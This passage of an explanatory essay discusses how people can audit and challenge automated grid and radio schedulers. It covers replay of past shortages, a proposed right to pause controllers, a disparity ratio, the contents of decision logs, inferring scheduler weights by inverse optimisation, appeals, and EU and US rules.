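The accountability for reasonableness framework requires a company to publish its rules and the reasons for them. For a scheduler, that means a table listing every weight, tier and kind of protected site, and who approved each one. The table should also include the defaults, since a blank field helped push Stanford's resident doctors to the back of the vaccine queue.

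Publishing documents about an automated system may not, alone, help the people affected understand its decisions. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied software that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications by risk. The government had published a peer review and an impact assessment, which assigns a system one of four impact levels based on answers to a questionnaire. Applicants discussing their cases on Reddit still could not work out how officials reached decisions, and they pieced together theories from one another's experiences. People who post about their visas may be more confused or unhappy than other applicants, but they are also the most likely to want to challenge a decision.

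If a household wants to know how the weights would affect its street, the company can answer by replay, which means running the scheduler again on the records of past shortages with different settings. Suppose the invented town had four one-hour shortages last winter, of 5, 10, 20 and 30 megawatts.

| Rule (invented example; megawatt-hours lost over the winter) | Homes | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
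| Homes cut first | 65 | 0 |
| Data centre cut first | 5 | 60 |
| Equal share outside the protected list | 43 | 22 |

Residents can judge the difference between 65 and 5 without studying the weights. Replay can also show which disputed settings, such as the hospital's price, do not affect the cuts.

Replay assumes that users would have behaved the same way under the other rules, but a data centre that expected to lose power first might have bought more generators. Four mild shortages are also weak evidence about a severe one, so the company should add invented cases as bad as the Texas freeze.

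### Limits that interrupt a scheduler

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) sets out who could stop an automated controller while it is running, on what evidence and for how long. The proposal covers electricity, heating in public buildings and traffic signals.

| Who may pause the controller | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
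| Municipal controller, an official whom the city designates | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality has crossed its limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

Any resident may ask for a pause, but only the municipal controller or the board can order a longer one. Every pause leads to a public notice, a machine-readable log and a report. The board must also require a plan to reduce the harm.

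While automated allocation is paused, the grid switches to a fallback that engineers have tested. Power cuts rotate among customers, with a cap on how unequal they can be, and circuits that serve clinics and lifts stay on. A fixed list of responses to equipment failures replaces machine learning in directing the power stations.

The main measure of fairness is a disparity ratio:

D = (protected group's lost energy ÷ its demand) ÷ (everyone else's lost energy ÷ their demand)

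When D is 1, the protected group and everyone else lose the same share of what they wanted. The suggested limit of 1.2 would let the protected group lose a share up to 20 percent larger before triggering a pause. Mushkani offers 1.2 as an illustration and wants each city to choose its own limit, because the choice is a value judgment.

Mushkani tested the idea in a simulated day of load shedding, divided into 15-minute steps. The protected group was customers with medical or accessibility needs.

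| Megawatt-hours lost | Protected group | Everyone else | Total | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 49.72 | 26.78 | 76.51 | 5.61 |
| With the right to override | 14.22 | 62.29 | 76.51 | 0.69 |

Judging by these figures, the protected group had about a quarter of the demand but bore 65 percent of the loss before the override and 19 percent after it. Equal treatment would have given the group about 19 megawatt-hours of the loss, and the limit of 1.2 would have allowed almost 22. The fallback cut the group's loss well below what the limit allowed, and everyone else's losses more than doubled.

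The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it would help a real city. All the data are synthetic. The ordinary controller minimised a weighted cost that disadvantaged the protected group, so the fall from 5.61 depends mostly on how unfair Mushkani made the starting point. Mushkani also held the total cut constant to isolate the effect on its distribution, so the result doesn't show that cuts can be shared more fairly without increasing the total. When Sundar and colleagues required more even losses on a damaged network, the total cut sometimes more than doubled. City staff and community organisations advised on the measures and fallbacks but did not endorse the limits, and nobody has tried the system on a working grid.

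The ratio D can also raise a false alarm early in a rota. If a rota has 18 blocks, protected customers might make up 25 percent of the town's demand but 30 percent of the demand in the block that goes first. After one turn, D would be (0.30 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.75), or about 1.29. That is enough to pause the rota, even if it would have treated the groups equally by the end. Measuring D over a whole cycle would avoid the false alarm but delay a justified one.

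Mushkani offers a proof that if the fallback keeps D within the limit at every step, D for the whole period also stays within the limit. The proof works only if the two groups' demands stay in the same proportion. Suppose the protected group wants 10 megawatts and everyone else wants 20, and both lose half for an hour. In the next hour the protected group still wants 10, everyone else wants 60, and there are no cuts. Over the two hours the protected group has lost 25 percent of its demand and everyone else 12.5 percent, so D is 2, although it did not exceed 1 in either hour. The fallback should therefore check the running total as well.

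This kind of limit works for a shortage that lasts for hours, but not for a relay, because people can challenge a relay's settings only before or after it acts.

### Records that let somebody rerun the decision

A log is complete when an outsider can run it through the same software and get the same cut. It has to contain the demand, supply and network state as the scheduler recorded them, including any wrong readings, along with the weights, lists and defaults in force and the software version. For a learned scheduler, the company has to save the trained model and any random numbers it used. If the program breaks ties by the order of users in a file, the auditor needs the file in that order. The company should also record any changes staff made by hand and which users actually lost power, because a switch may fail to open.

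With such a log, an auditor can correct one item at a time and see whether the result changes. If the town's company cut off the circuit where two of the six residents with breathing equipment were unregistered, the auditor could enter the true number and rerun the scheduler. If it then leaves the circuit on, the missing registrations caused the outage there. Otherwise, the auditor has to look for another cause.

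Radio schedulers make too many decisions to record them all. A cell with 106 resource blocks to allocate every half-millisecond makes 212,000 assignments a second, or about 18 billion a day. An operator could keep full records of emergency calls, which are rare, and a random sample of other decisions made when the cell is full. Somebody other than the operator should control the sampling. A sample can show that a kind of user regularly loses out, but it probably can't be used to explain why a particular person's video call failed.

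### Working out the weights from the cuts

An auditor can learn something even when the company refuses to reveal its settings. Suppose the town's scheduler covers a shortage of 30 megawatts by cutting homes and leaves the data centre on. It could have cut 25 megawatts from the data centre and 5 from homes instead. If it minimises a weighted sum of losses, the plan it chose cannot have scored worse than the alternative:

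30 × home weight ≤ 5 × home weight + 25 × data-centre weight

Subtracting 5 times the home weight from both sides and dividing by 25 shows that, unless a network limit forced the choice, the scheduler gave a megawatt at the data centre at least as much weight as a megawatt in homes. The two weights could be equal, in which case a tie-breaker decided the allocation.

The same comparison shows that the scheduler gives the hospital, the waterworks and the phones each at least as much weight as homes, but it doesn't show how the data centre ranks against those three. A larger shortage would show this. If the town is 60 megawatts short and the scheduler cuts all 50 megawatts from homes and 10 from the data centre, it gives the data centre no more weight than any of the other three.

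An auditor can learn the order of the weights from which users the scheduler cuts first, but to learn their size, the auditor needs cases in which cutting one user helps the grid more than cutting another. Suppose that one evening, cutting 1 megawatt at the hospital would relieve an overloaded line as much as cutting 3 megawatts of homes, and the scheduler cuts the homes. The hospital's weight per megawatt is then at least three times the homes'. If on another evening 1 megawatt at the hospital equals 12 of homes, and the scheduler cuts the hospital, its weight is at most twelve times theirs. Together the two evenings place the ratio between three and twelve, and other shortages can narrow that range.

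The general method is called inverse optimisation, which means starting from decisions and finding an objective that would make them the best, or nearly the best, choices. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews its methods and uses. In a simple version, the auditor looks for the smallest change to the published weights that would make every observed cut the best available choice. If no change is needed, the cuts are consistent with the published weights.

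Suppose the town's council approved a weight of 10 for homes and 5 for the data centre, but the scheduler cut the homes. The nearest weights consistent with that decision are 7.5 for each, and the company has to explain the difference. The auditor must also fix the scale of the weights, for example by setting their total, because if every weight were zero, any cut would count as optimal.

Real records contain errors, and operators sometimes depart from the best plan. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) deals with both problems. *Inverse Optimization* (2015), which shares its main title with a later review by Chan and colleagues, adds a measure of how well the recovered weights explain the decisions, much as statisticians measure how well a line fits data points. It cites applications including radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer and the electricity market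 run by MISO.

The biggest difficulty for an auditor is telling whether a cut was due to the weight given to a service or to a limit on the network. The company may have cut power to the homes because the line to them was overheating. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) shows how to work backwards from a decision to the limits that would make it optimal. A company could use the same mathematics to invent a limit that excuses almost any cut. The log therefore has to record the network's limits at the time of the cut, and an engineer independent of the company should check them.

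A learned scheduler may not be minimising any weighted sum, so the recovered weights only summarise its behaviour. A poor fit is still useful, because it means no short table of weights describes what the scheduler does. The method also cannot reveal intentions, because a forgotten default and a deliberate choice to favour the data centre would produce the same cuts.

### Appeals that change the rule

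An audit helps the people affected only if somebody has to act on it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) suggest four questions for judging any set of rules on AI: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. They distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. A framework in North Carolina, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who is not notified cannot use it to enforce that duty.

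Mushkani's proposal has a similar weakness. It lets any resident file a request but sets no deadline for an answer. A stronger procedure would require a regulator to reply within a fixed time and to order a rerun of the log when a complaint is plausible.

The regulator could then correct the individual's case, for example by registering a patient's equipment or arranging a larger battery, and change the rule for everyone in the same position. The American transplant network did both when it banned the race adjustment in kidney tests and restored the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Families and patients' groups should also be able to appeal, because the person most harmed by an outage may be dead or too ill to appeal.

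The regulator could take months over most appeals, as long as it decides them before the next winter. But a patient whose battery will not last through the power cuts in the published rota needs an answer within days, and the regulator could give a provisional one.

### What European law covers

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies that supply such a system must manage its risks, document it, and design it so that it records events automatically and a person can oversee and stop it. Companies that use it must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties would give an auditor much of the material needed to examine a scheduler, but only if the Act classes that scheduler as high-risk.

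For electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, the Act covers only "safety components". Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so software that only improves efficiency or reduces cost does not count. The user must also be an organisation that a national government has identified as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls this a "narrow gateway".

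The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that detects anomalies in a grid to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. The category excludes forecasts of demand and of grid imbalances, although the Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect the grid's stability. It also excludes AI that optimises a telecoms network and adapts it to customers' needs, so it probably excludes most radio schedulers and the agents that adjust network slices.

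None of the electricity examples is a system that chooses whom to cut off. Such a system helps prevent a collapse, so it seems to protect the grid directly. But a company could argue that its relays protect the grid and the scheduler only divides up the cut. That argument has some support, because the Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup would prevent the damage.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, makes this answer harder to sustain. It excludes systems used solely for aspects of performance or efficiency unrelated to safety, but any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts as high-risk. A load-shedding scheduler that could black out an ambulance control centre by mistake seems to meet that test. But a scheduler that leaves patients without power because its weights favour a data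 centre is working as designed, and the test does not cover whether those weights are defensible. If a scheduler does count as high-risk, the duty to manage risks could still bring its weights under scrutiny.

The Act has a broader rule for emergency services, listing as high-risk any AI intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritize police, fire or ambulance crews, or triage emergency patients. The Commission includes software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue, even if a person makes the decision, but excludes software that only transcribes calls. The European Emergency Number Association, in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, stresses that the Act does not ban these systems. A radio scheduler that helps determine whether an emergency call gets through is probably not high-risk, even though software that ranks the call after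 it arrives is.

The European Commission's *Article 86* page reproduces a provision that also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions involving some high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The provision excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power has no such right even if the grid's scheduler is high-risk, while a patient whom triage software moves down the queue may have one. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them.

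According to the research group AlgoSoc, the right to an explanation in European data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's where it applies. It covers decisions about individuals that are based on their personal data, so it is unlikely to help when a scheduler cuts off a whole circuit. An affected household may not be able to find out whether the AI Act covers the scheduler, because the Commission does not require a company to tell its suppliers that a government has designated it as critical.

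The July amendment also postponed the duties. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the listed uses.

| System | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|
| Safety components of infrastructure; emergency-call, dispatch and triage software | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, including some medical devices for triage | 2 August 2028 |
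| Systems already in use on the starting date | After a significant change in their design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private network company that installs a scheduler in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. Retraining a learned scheduler might change who loses power without counting as a change in design.

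### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law for private companies' grid software. NERC's reliability standards govern emergency plans and automatic relays, and Mushkani cites them as models of time-limited authority. The standards apply to a power cut whether a person, a relay or a learned policy initiates it, so a utility cannot avoid them by using AI. However, they do not give customers a way to challenge the order of the cuts.

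Federal rules on AI mostly concern the government's own systems, and Gaikwad and colleagues trace how these rules have changed. Since December 2020, agencies have had to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum also required notice to the people affected, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. A person can therefore appeal a decision, but the memorandum no longer requires the agency to tell them that AI played a part in it. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a review that searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out 45 federal requirements on AI and found it for fewer than 40 percent of them.

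These memoranda do not bind PJM, private utilities or phone companies. For them, the most relevant rules are often laws about who gets priority, such as the Texas requirement to map critical gas facilities every year. That map can be corrected regardless of which software uses it.

### Operators' objections

Operators' most serious objection is that outsiders could destabilise the grid. Pausing a controller while the frequency is falling may turn a local outage into a national one, and switching back and forth between two controllers can also cause problems. To prevent this, a challenge should be able to change who loses power but not how much load the grid sheds. No live override should affect the automatic relays, and only a tested fallback should take over from a paused scheduler. Mushkani would first run new controllers in "shadow mode", where they make decisions without switching anything,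 and have staff record any oscillations.

This reply is convincing for pauses of a few hours. A 30-day hold is riskier, because a fallback that engineers tested in a mild spring might perform badly in a January freeze. The board should have to renew a long hold when conditions change, and the operator should be able to suspend the hold in an emergency and explain why afterwards.

Liability gives operators a reason to keep poor records, because a court could use a complete log to establish that the operator knew about a patient on the circuit it cut off. Mushkani recommends "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without punishing staff. These make engineers more willing to report mistakes, but bereaved families may see them as a way for the operator to escape responsibility.

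A law could protect companies from liability if they followed a published, approved rule and kept full logs, and presume fault where logs are missing. American phone companies already have a similar protection when they put priority lines first. The protection should not extend to a company that ignored a warning that its data were wrong.

Detailed logs raise the same security worry as the full text of Britain's rota protocol, since they would show an attacker which lines are close to their limits. Somebody could also lobby the board for an override that moves the cuts to a different district. Mushkani acknowledges the danger of strategic overrides.

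Companies can reduce these risks without keeping everything secret. They can publish totals for each group of customers after a delay and let an auditor rerun the full log on a secure computer. On the day they create each log, they can also publish its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the network, but the auditor can later use it to check that the company has not rewritten the log.
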